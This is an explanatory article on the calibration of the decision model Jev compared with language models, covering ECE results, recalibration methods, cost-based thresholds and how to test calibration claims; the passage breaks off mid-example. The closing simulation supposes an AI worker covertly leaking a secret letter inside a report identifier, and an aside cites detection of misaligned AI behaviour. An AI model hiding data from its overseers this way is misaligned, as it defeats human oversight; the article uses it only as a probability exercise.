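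A reward can also include a proper scoring rule. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a method named RLCR, in which the model writes an answer and a confidence c, and a Brier penalty is added to the usual reward. With equal weights, the reward is Y − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the average reward is highest at c = q, where it equals

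q − q(1 − q) = q²

Since q² rises with q, the model also gets a higher reward for an answer that is more likely to be correct. The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90% without lowering accuracy, including on datasets not used in training.

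Calibration also depends on the model's starting point before reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding supervised training on calibrated confidence statements before reinforcement learning lowered one existing method's ECE on a mathematics test from 0.291 to 0.088. Supervised training alone improved calibration but made confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones on unfamiliar tasks. Reinforcement learning then restored that ranking. Overconfidence therefore results from particular rewards and starting points, and developers of text-generating models can train against it.

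### Jev against nineteen language models

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared Jev 1.13 with 19 current language models and a number of open decision models on 18 classification tasks with 7,977 items. The tasks include recognising emotions, political ideology, features of Indian English and empathy in online peer-support conversations. They registered their hypotheses in advance, used three tasks as a pilot and based their main results on the other 15.

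None of the 19 services returned usable token probabilities, so the language models wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 next to each answer. Ibrahim and Zaki used the confidence value returned by Jev. Jev's top-label probability would have given a similar median ECE, 0.168 instead of 0.157.

The table shows medians over the 15 tasks, except for the cost, which covers all 18.

| Model | ECE | ECE, bins of equal size | ECE after fitted temperature | Answers at 0.9 or above | Of those, right | Cost per 1,000 items |
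|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 26% | 86% | $6.08 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% | $7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.090 | 10% | 94% | $1.65 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.121 | 38% | 82% | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.083 | 74% | 80% | $0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.127 | 76% | 74% | $1.02 |
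| Llama 4 Scout | 0.312 | 0.334 | 0.060 | 53% | 65% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.133 | 86% | 64% | $0.12 |

Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki measured this with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and then averages the categories equally. The median gap was 11.6 points. This comparison favours the language models because it picks the best of 19 for each task using the same items it scores them on. Jev's median score of 0.581 was still higher than that of five of the 19 language models. Running all 18 tasks cost $0.21 with Jev and between $0.34 and $62.99 with the language models.

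Jev was better calibrated than 16 of the 19 language models and worse calibrated than the other three, all from Anthropic. Accuracy doesn't explain why those three did better, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median macro-F1, 0.669, but an ECE of 0.189. Some language models can now state their confidence reliably, contrary to the usual generalisation.

Part of the Claude models' lead comes from their round confidence values, which fall into fewer bins and so lower the ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers in total, with an expected accuracy of 70% in every bin. Chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.057 if its confidence values are spread evenly over 12 bins, but only about 0.033 if they are spread over four. Jev doesn't get this benefit because its values are spread over the whole range. Using bins with equal numbers of answers removes the difference, and Sonnet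 5 then loses its lead over Jev. Opus 5 keeps a clear lead, although the confidence intervals for its median and Jev's overlap.

A user needs few labels to close the gap. Ibrahim and Zaki fitted one temperature per model on the three pilot tasks and applied it to the other 15 tasks. This correction raised the number of language models with a lower ECE than Jev from three to 15. Jev's fitted temperature was 2.66, a sign of overconfidence. But a low ECE after such a correction can be of little use. Llama 4 Scout's temperature was 8.4, which turns a stated 0.95 into 0.59 and a stated 0.85 into 0.55. Its corrected probability on every item is close to its average accuracy, so no answer would reach a threshold of 0.9.

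Some open decision models show the same weakness without any correction. Verdict, which has 0.15 billion parameters, had a median ECE of 0.086. But on the median task none of its answers reached 0.9 confidence, and it recognised features of Indian English correctly in 2% of cases.

### Where Jev failed and where it did well

Jev's largest error was on the empathy task, which asks whether a reply explores the other person's feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. Jev gave 78% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 38% of those were right. It chose "not at all" for 422 of the 498 replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake about as often, so the difficulty isn't specific to decision models.

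Some of this error may come from the sample. The test set contains 166 replies of each kind, regardless of how common each kind is in real conversations. Jev answered "not at all" for 92% of the replies with no exploration, 80% of those with weak exploration and 82% of those with strong exploration. With equal shares, that answer is right 36% of the time. If 80% of ordinary replies contained no exploration and the rest were evenly divided, it would be right 82% of the time. Jev would still barely distinguish the three kinds, but its confidence would be much closer to its accuracy. Most of the tasks use similarly balanced samples, so the language models' ECEs in this comparison also reflect artificial base rates.

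On Indian English, Jev had an ECE of 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison, and was right 71% of the time. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected it to be poorly calibrated there, because automatic systems often do badly on dialects. Opus 5 had an ECE of 0.272 and was right 45% of the time. A model that leads in the median over 15 tasks therefore won't necessarily lead on each of them.

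Neither kind of model's confidence reflected disagreement between people. The original dataset for the politeness task includes five annotators' ratings of each text, so confidence that tracked disagreement would be lower where those ratings were further apart. For Jev and five language models, no correlation between confidence and the spread of ratings was stronger than 0.14, and in the only statistically significant ones, confidence was higher where annotators disagreed more.

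### The same kind of network with a different readout

Ibrahim and Zaki compared Jev's probabilities with ones a language model wrote out in its answers, so their results can't show whether Jev is better calibrated than a language model's token probabilities. *JEV versus LLMs* makes that comparison on eight political-science tasks with human labels. When each question was asked once, Jev had a lower ECE than GPT-6 Luna on all eight. Luna's token probabilities were often extreme. In a task that asked which of two European parties was further to the right, 74% of them were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% of Jev's.

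Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary chat model run with its reasoning switched off, gave probabilities that extreme only 16% of the time in the party task. Its ECE was lower than Jev's on the four tasks that compare two texts and higher on three of the four that assign labels. Deußer and colleagues had already found it much better calibrated than Jev on German contract clauses. So a model that can generate text is sometimes as well calibrated as Jev when a program reads its option probabilities directly.

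The same model's measured calibration can change with how its probabilities are read out. In a task about types of terrorist attack, Luna was better calibrated than Jev when Luna wrote its probabilities as text. Yet the older GPT-5.6 Luna, which also wrote its confidence as text, had the worst median ECE of all the models Ibrahim and Zaki tested. The tasks, model versions and prompts differ, so neither result supports a general preference for written or token probabilities.

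Training matters at least as much. The supervised models of Yaldiz and colleagues are in effect decision models, because they answer with one token and learn from a proper scoring rule. This training more than halved the 8B model's ECE in both tests above. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) found that unadapted token probabilities were extremely poor for tasks such as sentiment and intent classification. Supervised training made the decisions much better, but overfitting still distorted the probabilities, which a separate calibration step improved. Softplan's narrow model also needed separate calibration because of overfitting.

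Training a model to make calibrated decisions doesn't always improve its calibration much. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Maio's open imitation of TypeSafe's method alongside the untrained network it is based on, using the same letters as answer options for both. Training raised the median macro-F1 from 0.278 to 0.361 but lowered the median ECE only from 0.144 to 0.128. This model has 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than most of the others, so the result may not apply to Jev.

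OpenAI blurred the distinction further on 6 October 2026, when it released a test version of its Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed answers. OpenAI says the API is ten times faster than its usual interface for generating text. That speed suggests the service doesn't write out reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities come from answer tokens or from a separately trained head. If they are Luna's ordinary token probabilities, they will probably be as extreme as those in the party task.

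Saha tested the service and five other decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. People had labelled each log as passing or failing, and OpenAI's scores separated the passing logs from the failing ones best. With a suitable threshold, the OpenAI service, Perplexity's model and the larger of Liquid's two models each found at least 80% of the failures, and at least 80% of the logs each one flagged were failures. Jev didn't reach both targets at any threshold. The test used a small sample and measured how well the models ranked the logs, so it doesn't show whether their scores were calibrated.

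### What a decision model gives up by not reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues found that models that reasoned before answering were on average three percentage points more accurate, across all datasets and model sizes, than supervised models that answered immediately. On one set of science questions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 79% to 86%. Successful reasoning justifies more extreme probabilities because it makes the answer more likely to be right. But training with the standard reward raises confidence more than accuracy.

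Reasoning can also help a model find the right probability. Before stating its confidence, a language model can write out the steps of arithmetic behind the base-rate correction that turned a spam probability of 0.70 into 0.11. A decision model has to do the equivalent in a single pass, and the reported 0.92 for a fair coin suggests that Jev sometimes fails at much simpler cases. A decision model also lacks the evidence that written reasoning contains about whether the answer is right. According to MIT EECS, a classifier trained on a model's outputs improved when its input included the passages in which the model discussed its own uncertainty, particularly for smaller models.

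Reasoning doesn't account for all of the accuracy gap between Jev and the language models. Ibrahim and Zaki ran Kimi K2.6 with reasoning switched off, and its median macro-F1 was still higher than Jev's. Size and training data probably explain part of the difference.

In return, a decision model is fast. *JEV versus LLMs* measured 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision for Jev and 0.75 to 1.04 seconds for GPT-6 Luna without reasoning. The price advantage is less certain, because Luna's answers were only about four tokens long and TypeSafe charged for more input tokens. At OpenAI's reduced rate for requests that can wait up to a day, Luna was cheaper on six of seven tasks and cost about the same on the seventh.

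A company can recover much of the lost accuracy by sending only the uncertain cases to a model that reasons. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and passed the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This combination had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. With Gemma 4 31B as the second model and a threshold of 0.5, the combination was right 63.8% of the time, more often than Gemma alone (62.6%), because the two models make different mistakes. With a threshold of 0.8, however, the combination cost 13% more than Gemma alone because Gemma is so cheap.

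## Correcting the probabilities with local labels and setting thresholds

A company that passes Jev's uncertain answers to a second model or a person needs a threshold for deciding which answers to pass on. A returned probability of 0.8 corresponds to different error rates on different tasks, so a threshold that works for one task may fail on another. Molas therefore advises developers to treat Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples. To do this, a developer has people label a sample of real cases, then fits a formula that converts each probability Jev returns into a corrected one.

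### Fitting a temperature

The simplest correction adjusts one number, the temperature T. The developer raises every returned probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which has the same effect as dividing the raw scores by T. To choose T, the developer computes the average log-loss on the labelled cases for each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In their October 2026 benchmark, Rafe and Das tried 120 values of T between 0.2 and 20.

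Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to each of its answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, but only 75 are right. The average log-loss is 0.655 at a temperature of T = 1, 0.562 at T = 2 and 0.593 at T = 4. The best value is 2, because it turns 0.90 into 0.75. The same temperature turns 0.80 into 0.67. If the model's answers at 0.80 are right 67% of the time, one temperature corrects both groups. If they are right 80% of the time, no single temperature can correct both, and the fitted value will leave the first group's probabilities too high and make the second group's too low.

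Fitting a temperature takes few labels because it is only one number. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) notes that the method also extends to many classes without first splitting the question into yes-or-no problems. But a temperature can't correct for a different base rate, as the spam example showed.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a second number. The developer fits the logistic regression that gives the calibration slope b and the intercept a, and then uses the fitted curve as the correction:

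corrected p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b · ln[p / (1 − p)]))

The slope b makes the probabilities more or less extreme, as a temperature does, and the intercept a moves all of them up or down. The earlier correction from a company with 50% spam to one with 5% is the special case b = 1 and a = −2.94. The two-parameter correction that removed most of the error on the Texas crash reports was also Platt scaling.

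The number of labels needed depends on how common the rarer outcome is. If a statement is true in 2.7% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 labels will contain about 27 true ones. A sample of 50 will contain about one or two, too few to fit a curve.

The formula applies to yes-or-no outcomes, so a question with 77 options would need 77 curves, each fitted on very few positive examples. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) avoids this by fitting a single curve to one yes-or-no outcome, whether the top answer is right, whichever option it is. Every label then contributes to the fit, but the curve can't correct a model that is overconfident about "billing" and underconfident about "technical".

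More flexible methods can correct such differences. In Dirichlet calibration, the correction for "cyclist" in an image also depends on the probabilities of "motorcyclist" and "pedestrian", according to ERR Novaator's report on Kängsepp's thesis. This worked better than a temperature in image classification tests. But with 77 options there are 77 × 77 = 5,929 such influences, and with few labels the method can fit chance errors as if they were permanent, which makes the probabilities worse on new cases. Kängsepp and his co-authors reduce this risk by limiting how strongly one option's probability can affect another's correction.

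### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never get a lower corrected one. The developer sorts the labelled cases by stated probability and computes the share of right answers at each level. Wherever that share falls from one level to the next, the two levels are merged into one and get their joint average. The merging continues until the shares never fall. Take 40 answers at four levels:

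| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The share falls from 0.70 to 0.60 between the second and third levels, so both get 13/20 = 0.65.

This method can follow any rising curve, including one that is accurate at high probabilities and wrong in the middle range. It needs far more labels because it estimates each step from only the cases in that step. With 10 answers, a correct share of 0.65 has a standard error of 15 percentage points. To measure a correct share of 0.95 with a standard error of two points, a developer needs about 120 answers on that step alone. If the highest step contains only three answers and all three happen to be right, the corrected probability there is 1.

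### Why a wrong ranking stays wrong

Suppose a model gives a phishing email a 0.20 probability of being phishing and a harmless newsletter 0.60. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope both leave the newsletter with the higher probability, and isotonic regression can at most make the two equal. With any of these corrections, a threshold low enough to catch the phishing email also flags the newsletter. Platt scaling with a negative slope would reverse their order, but it would also reverse every other pair, so it only helps if the ranking is mostly backwards.

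With more than two options, applying a temperature can change which of two tickets has the higher top-label probability, because the result also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options. But the top answer for each ticket stays the same, so a temperature doesn't correct any wrong answers.

A correction can therefore calibrate a bad model without making it useful. On the yes-or-no questions in Rafe and Das's workflow benchmark, both versions of Laya ranked cases worse than chance. Fitting a temperature still reduced ECE on the benchmark from 0.156 to 0.068 for one version and from 0.279 to 0.044 for the other, but only by moving the probabilities towards an even split.

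### Fifty labels for 77 kinds of banking request

Banking77 is a public dataset of customer messages to a bank, each labelled with one of 77 intents. On 30 September 2026, Islam, a data engineer at Verne, sent 1,232 of these messages to Jev 1.13 for $0.094. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%.

The gap of 8.6 points equals the ECE of 0.086, so practically every bin must have been overconfident. Underconfident bins would have made the average gap smaller than the ECE. The overconfidence was uneven. Jev assigned a confidence of 1.0 to 41% of its answers, and 97.5% of those were right. For the remaining answers, the totals imply an average confidence of about 0.80 and an accuracy of about 67%.

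Islam then fitted a temperature on some of the messages and tested it on others, using 50 random splits. The median ECE on the test messages fell from 0.092 to 0.059 with 50 labels, which is fewer than one per intent, and to 0.058 with 400. Since the extra 350 labels barely helped, 50 were enough to estimate the temperature, and most of the remaining error must have other causes. One is the group of answers with a probability of 1.0, which the temperature can't change because 1 raised to any power is still 1. These answers contribute about 0.010 to the ECE. A more flexible correction might do better with 400 labels, but would be risky with 50.

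For 6.2% of the messages, about 76, Jev gave the right intent a probability of exactly 0. These messages make up almost a third of Jev's mistakes. No temperature can change these zeros, since 0 raised to a positive power is still 0, and a program that falls back on Jev's second choice won't find the right intent either. A developer who fits a temperature to the full list of probabilities also has to replace the zeros with a small number first, because the log-loss of a right answer with probability 0 is infinite. The choice of number affects the result.

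The error is reproducible. Deußer and colleagues got almost identical results for Jev on the same dataset. Rafe and Das, who used neutral option names and 616 messages, measured an accuracy of 82.1% and an ECE of 0.073. A correction for this list of intents would therefore probably work in all three set-ups, but these results are little evidence that it would work for a different list or another bank's customers.

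### How far a correction carries over

Rafe and Das fitted temperatures separately for each task. The table shows the ECE of Jev and the open model Kev-9B before and after fitting, measured on cases not used for the fit.

| Task | Options | Jev, as delivered | Jev, refitted | Kev-9B, as delivered | Kev-9B, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow decisions | 2–5 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.047 |
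| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.377 | 0.046 |
| Will a conversation turn into an attack? | 2 | 0.365 | 0.084 | 0.270 | 0.075 |
| Is the speaker in a position of power? | 2 | 0.247 | 0.069 | 0.120 | 0.037 |
| Emotion of a post | 6 | 0.314 | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| Politeness of a request | 3 | 0.085 | 0.048 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

Jev needed no correction for the assistant requests and a large one for emotions, while Kev-9B needed a large correction for the assistant requests and none for emotions. A temperature that suits one row would therefore be wrong for another, even for the same model. The refitted values for the last four tasks are better than they look, because with about 500 cases in ten equal bins and an accuracy of 50% to 65%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.055 by chance. For Jev, a local temperature removed most of the error detectable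 with a sample of this size.

Ibrahim and Zaki fitted a correction on three pilot tasks, and it lowered Jev's median ECE on 15 other tasks by less than a quarter. On the four social-science tasks in the table, the local temperatures lowered the average ECE by almost three quarters, from 0.25 to 0.07. The two studies cover different tasks, but the difference in their results suggests that much of the correction is specific to the task.

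A correction can carry over to other datasets. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions and, like Jev, classifies them without task-specific training. One temperature per version of CLIP worked across datasets and prompts. Perhaps CLIP's errors were more uniform than those of a model that answers questions on any subject. Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, objects that most evaluations of corrections report only an overall result and don't check different conditions within a dataset. A company with several kinds of tickets should therefore check a correction on each kind.

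### What a wrong threshold costs

Suppose a wrong automatic action costs 20 times as much as a human review, and reviewers are always right. If the model's answer is right with probability p, acting on it costs, on average, 20(1 − p) times as much as a review. Acting is cheaper only if p is above 0.95, so the program should act above that threshold and otherwise ask a person.

Now suppose that the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to its answers on 1,000 tickets, but only 85% of the answers are right. If 95% were right, acting on them would cost the same as reviewing them, 1,000 reviews. But if the program acts, it makes 150 mistakes instead of 50, and those 150 cost as much as 3,000 reviews, 2,000 more than having people check every ticket. Underconfidence also costs money. If the model assigns 0.90 to answers that are right 97% of the time, the company pays for a full review of each ticket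 when acting would have cost an average of 0.6 of one. Typedbench's cost tests showed losses from underconfidence for Jev.

The company can correct the probabilities or move the threshold. If these are yes-or-no questions and a single temperature T describes the overconfidence, T is about 1.70, and a stated probability must be at least 0.993 for the corrected probability to reach 0.95. Because Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, the program could act only on answers with a stated probability of 1.00.

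The same costs applied to Islam's results show why a target for the average error rate isn't enough. At a target of 95% correct, she found that about 58% to 60% of the messages could skip a person. The table uses 59% and assumes 10,000 similar messages:

| Policy | Automatic | Wrong | Reviewed | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Act on answers at 1.0 | 4,100 | about 103 | 5,900 | 7,950 |
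| Act at the 95% target | 5,900 | 295 | 4,100 | 10,000 |
| Act on everything | 10,000 | 2,050 | 0 | 41,000 |

Lowering the threshold to meet the 95% target saves nothing. Only about 89% of the 1,800 messages it adds are right, so acting on them costs more than twice as much as reviewing them. The average still reaches 95% because it includes the answers at 1.0. A cost rule has to compare the accuracy of the answers just above the threshold with 95%, which takes more labels in that range than measuring an average does.

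### Tuning a threshold on 100 agent logs

A developer who wants to find as many errors as possible without too many false alarms can also choose a threshold without correcting the probabilities. Saha and her co-author Hamel Husain give an example in which a model scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates the two perfectly, even though 0.40 is far from the true probability of 1. The usual default of 0.50 finds no failures.

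Researchers tested how well six decision models found errors, such as failed bookings, in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. They tuned each model's threshold for the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For models that could reach at least 80% on both, they considered only thresholds that did so on the tuning data, when any existed. They suggest five-fold cross-validation, which splits the logs into five parts, chooses the threshold on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test.

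The OpenAI service, Perplexity's model and Liquid's larger model could reach both minimums. Tuning improved Liquid's smaller model and Cloudflare's Clef Flash more than it improved these three, but the two still did not catch up.

The sample is small for such a comparison. Even if half of the 100 logs contained errors, a model that found 40 of those 50 would have a recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. A model just above the 80% line may be no better than one just below it. The logs also come from a single agent, so there is little reason to expect the models to rank in the same order on other work.

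### The error rate that a threshold delivers

Rafe and Das tested how thresholds chosen for a 5% error rate perform on new cases. They used labelled cases to choose each threshold, accepting as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among them to at most 5%. They then measured its coverage, the share of new cases that reach the threshold, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. The last two rows of the table show a stricter method, explained below.

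| Jev 1.13.0 | CLINC150, 150 options | Workflow decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 93% | 17% |
| Selective risk | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Upper bound on the risk (95% confidence) | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| Coverage with a guarantee | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| Selective risk with a guarantee | 0.9% | 2.4% |

Jev had an ECE of about 0.03 on both tasks, yet it could handle 93% of the cases automatically on one and 17% on the other. A model can have low calibration error even when few of its answers are nearly certain. On the three hardest social-science tasks, no model kept its error rate below 5% on more than 17% of the cases, so people would have to review at least 83% of them.

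Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in coverage. The language model Qwen3.6-27B, scored by the likelihood it gave each option, was right on 73.3% of the workflow decisions, and Jev on 73.2%. With a threshold chosen in the same way, Qwen covered 41% of the decisions with a selective risk of 4.9%, because its mistakes had lower probabilities than Jev's. Jev's rounding to two decimals doesn't explain the difference, since rounding Qwen's probabilities the same way barely changed its coverage.

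The workflow results also depend on labels from a language model with roughly four billion parameters. Each label is the consensus of three answers from that model, and a fresh answer from it matched such a consensus only 73.5% of the time. Some of Jev's answers that were marked wrong may therefore be correct.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The simple method picks the lowest threshold that just meets the target on the labelled cases. If those cases happen to be slightly easier than usual, the real error rate is above 5%. Rafe and Das therefore also used a method named Learn-then-Test, which allows for bad luck in the sample:

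1. The developer fixes 50 candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each one, the developer counts how many labelled cases it accepts and how many of those answers are wrong.
3. A binomial test gives the chance of seeing so few errors if the real error rate were 5%. A threshold passes only if that chance is at most 0.1/50 = 0.002. Dividing by 50 compensates for having 50 chances to get lucky.
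4. The program uses the lowest threshold that passes.

The threshold then has at least a 90% chance of keeping the error rate among accepted new cases at or below 5%. The chance comes from which cases are drawn into the labelled sample. If many companies each drew a sample and followed these steps, at least nine in ten would get a threshold that meets the target.

To pass the test, a threshold must accept at least 122 labelled cases, even if every answer is right, because 0.95¹²¹ is slightly above 0.002. If it accepts 300, at most four may be wrong, an error rate of 1.3%. This strictness explains why Jev's coverage on CLINC150 fell from 93% to 52.8% while its selective risk fell to 0.9%, far below the target. More labels would allow a lower threshold, since the test could then distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 5%.

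The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities, because the test only counts errors above each threshold, but the probabilities must separate reliable answers from doubtful ones. When Gemma-4-31B wrote its probabilities as text, its guaranteed coverage on CLINC150 was 50.7%. When Rafe and Das read the likelihoods of the options instead, the model almost always chose the same answers, but gave 96% of them a probability of at least 0.999. No candidate threshold could separate the reliable answers from the rest, so the guaranteed coverage was zero.

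### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. A new product, a holiday season or a changed label definition can break this assumption, and the calculation would not reveal it.

Out-of-scope requests can push the error rate well above the level a threshold was chosen to maintain. CLINC150 includes messages that fit none of its 150 intents. In a related test, Rafe and Das chose a threshold to keep the error rate on ordinary requests near 5%. Jev answered 92% of the ordinary requests with an error rate of 4.7%, but it also accepted 31% of the out-of-scope messages and necessarily sent them all to the wrong place. If 5% of all messages are out of scope, the error rate among accepted messages rises to about 6.4%. If a quarter are, as in the test, it rises to about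 14%.

When the researchers added an explicit "out of scope" option, Jev accepted 19.5% of these messages instead of 31% and still answered 92.5% of the ordinary messages. Kev-9B accepted only 1.5% even without the option, but it answered only 61% of the ordinary messages. The better model depends on whether misdirecting a message is worse than having to review one.

The way a company collects labels can break the assumption too. If it only keeps labels from tickets that its staff reviewed, it has none for the tickets above the threshold, where an undetected rise in errors does the most damage. It can avoid this by also having staff review a random sample of the automatic decisions. At an error rate of 5%, about 475 checks give a standard error of one percentage point. The company should repeat the checks whenever the model version, the question or the list of options changes, because the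 old labels measure the old set-up's accuracy.

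## What evidence would support a claim of calibration across domains

A company that labels its own tickets can measure how well calibrated Jev's probabilities are on those tickets. But TypeSafe promises probabilities that customers can use before they have labelled anything. Evidence for that promise has to come from domains where nobody has fitted a correction, and from enough of them to justify a conclusion about untested domains.

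### A claim that can fail

The claim that Jev is calibrated is hard to refute as it stands, because TypeSafe could blame any bad result on unusual data, poor wording or wrong labels. A version that can fail would name a model version, a list of domains, a labelling procedure and a bound ε. It would then state that, for every domain D on the list, every question type t and every band b of stated probabilities,

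|acc(D, t, b) − conf(D, t, b)| ≤ ε

without any correction fitted on labels from D. Here conf is the average stated probability in the band and acc is the observed frequency. Testers should use the probability of "yes" for nouls and the cumulative probabilities for scores, because errors can cancel in the top-label probability and in the expected level.

How small ε has to be depends on the use. An ε of five percentage points may be good enough for sorting a queue. But at a stated probability of 0.95, it allows an error rate of 10% instead of 5%, which means twice as many mistakes.

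The list of domains can be short. Jev 1.13 would fail at any reasonable bound if the list included emotions in short messages, where its ECE is 0.279. With a list limited to exam questions and requests to an assistant, it might meet a bound of five points, and customers could see whether the list covered their own work.

An average over many datasets can't support a claim about each of them. *OmniDecisionBench* reports an average ECE of 0.026 for Jev 1.14 over 25 datasets with choice questions. Up to six of the 25 could have an ECE above 0.10 without contradicting that average. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers, describes a case where pooling hid most of the error. In detecting misaligned behaviour by AI systems, the pooled ECE was 0.047, but the median for the individual benchmarks was 0.168.

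### Domains, labels and wordings

Testers should fix the domains, questions and measures before they see any results. In at least seven of the papers in Tang and Zheng's review, the design, metric or threshold changed after an evaluation. In one, several redesigns of the inputs raised the main correlation from 0.576 to 0.797. By contrast, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a test of how added options affect Jev, registered its analysis in advance, including the filter for a later sensitivity check.

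The domains should also be a random sample from a list of real uses. Existing benchmarks weren't built this way. Sharma and colleagues chose their seven generators to cover different capabilities, "not to sample domains", and other researchers used public datasets because these already had labels. Ling and colleagues, cited by Rafe and Das, analyzed 2,170 public software projects that call Jev. Those projects may be a better starting point, although a random sample of them would represent only public uses.

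Labels should come from outcomes, such as whether a customer cancelled, or from people who haven't seen Jev's answer. Labels from a larger model would only test whether Jev imitates that model.

The items should be new, so that the model can't have memorised them. Questions about events after training ended meet this condition. Generated items do too, but they can be very repetitive. When Sharma and colleagues generated 6,000 phishing emails to train a comparison model, 273 of their 500 test emails appeared word for word in that set, and 493 did if digits are ignored. They removed the duplicates before training.

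Testers should word each question several ways, because a customer will write only one version and can't know whether it is a good one. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, restating the same priority rule moved Jev's accuracy by up to 24 points. If the stated probabilities don't move with the accuracy, the calibration error changes too. The order of the options also matters. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented the same items in eight ways, which barely changed the accuracy of two Jev versions but enlarged the set of items they failed by 27% to 28%. Testers should report results for the worst wording and order as well as the average.

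### How many labels it takes

To check a stated probability p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

labels. For p = 0.90 and a margin of three points, that is 384. The same margin is too loose near certainty, where a three-point error can quadruple the error rate, so the last column of the table uses a margin of 30% of the stated error rate.

| Stated probability | Labels for a margin of 3 points | Labels for a margin of 30% of the error rate |
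|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,067 | 43 |
| 0.70 | 896 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 384 | 384 |
| 0.95 | 203 | 811 |
| 0.99 | 42 | 4,226 |

Ten domains, three question types and five bands make 150 cells. At 384 labels each, the test needs 57,600 labels, or 480 hours of work at 30 seconds per label. This is optimistic because it treats every band as if it were at 0.90. With bands centred on 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, a three-point margin requires about 107,000 labels. Both figures also assume that answers are independent, but answers to questions about the same text tend to be wrong together. Rafe and Das therefore resample whole tickets or records when they compute confidence intervals.

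Deußer and colleagues showed that the requests cost almost nothing. A tester can therefore run the model on many cases and pay people to label only as many as each band needs, as long as the final ECE weights each band by its natural share of the cases.

Even 384 labels per cell may be too few to prove the claim. If the bound is five points and the margin of error is three, the tester can rule out an error above the bound only when the measured gap is two points or less. A perfectly calibrated model would show a larger gap in about one cell in five. Four times as many labels would halve the margin, and a perfectly calibrated model would then almost always pass.

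Chance also makes the worst cell look worse than it is. Across 150 cells with a predicted probability of 0.90 and 384 labels each, a perfectly calibrated model's largest gap would typically be more than four percentage points. The tester should therefore simulate the largest gap for a perfect model, as with the null ECE. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, confirmed the problem on simulated data with known true probabilities. They measured the largest error among 53 groups of cases in one simulation and 45 in another, and even the true probabilities appeared to have some error at every sample size they tried.

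### Cases with a known probability

Simulated cases of this kind need no labels, because each one reveals the model's full error. In one of Dai and colleagues' simulations, an AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by placing it in a report's 16-letter identifier. It does so half the time, at a position that depends on the type of report. Suppose the model learns that the secret letter is one of eight, and one of those eight stands at that position. A leak produces this particular letter with probability 1/8 and a random identifier produces it with probability 1/26, so the probability of a leak is

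(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765

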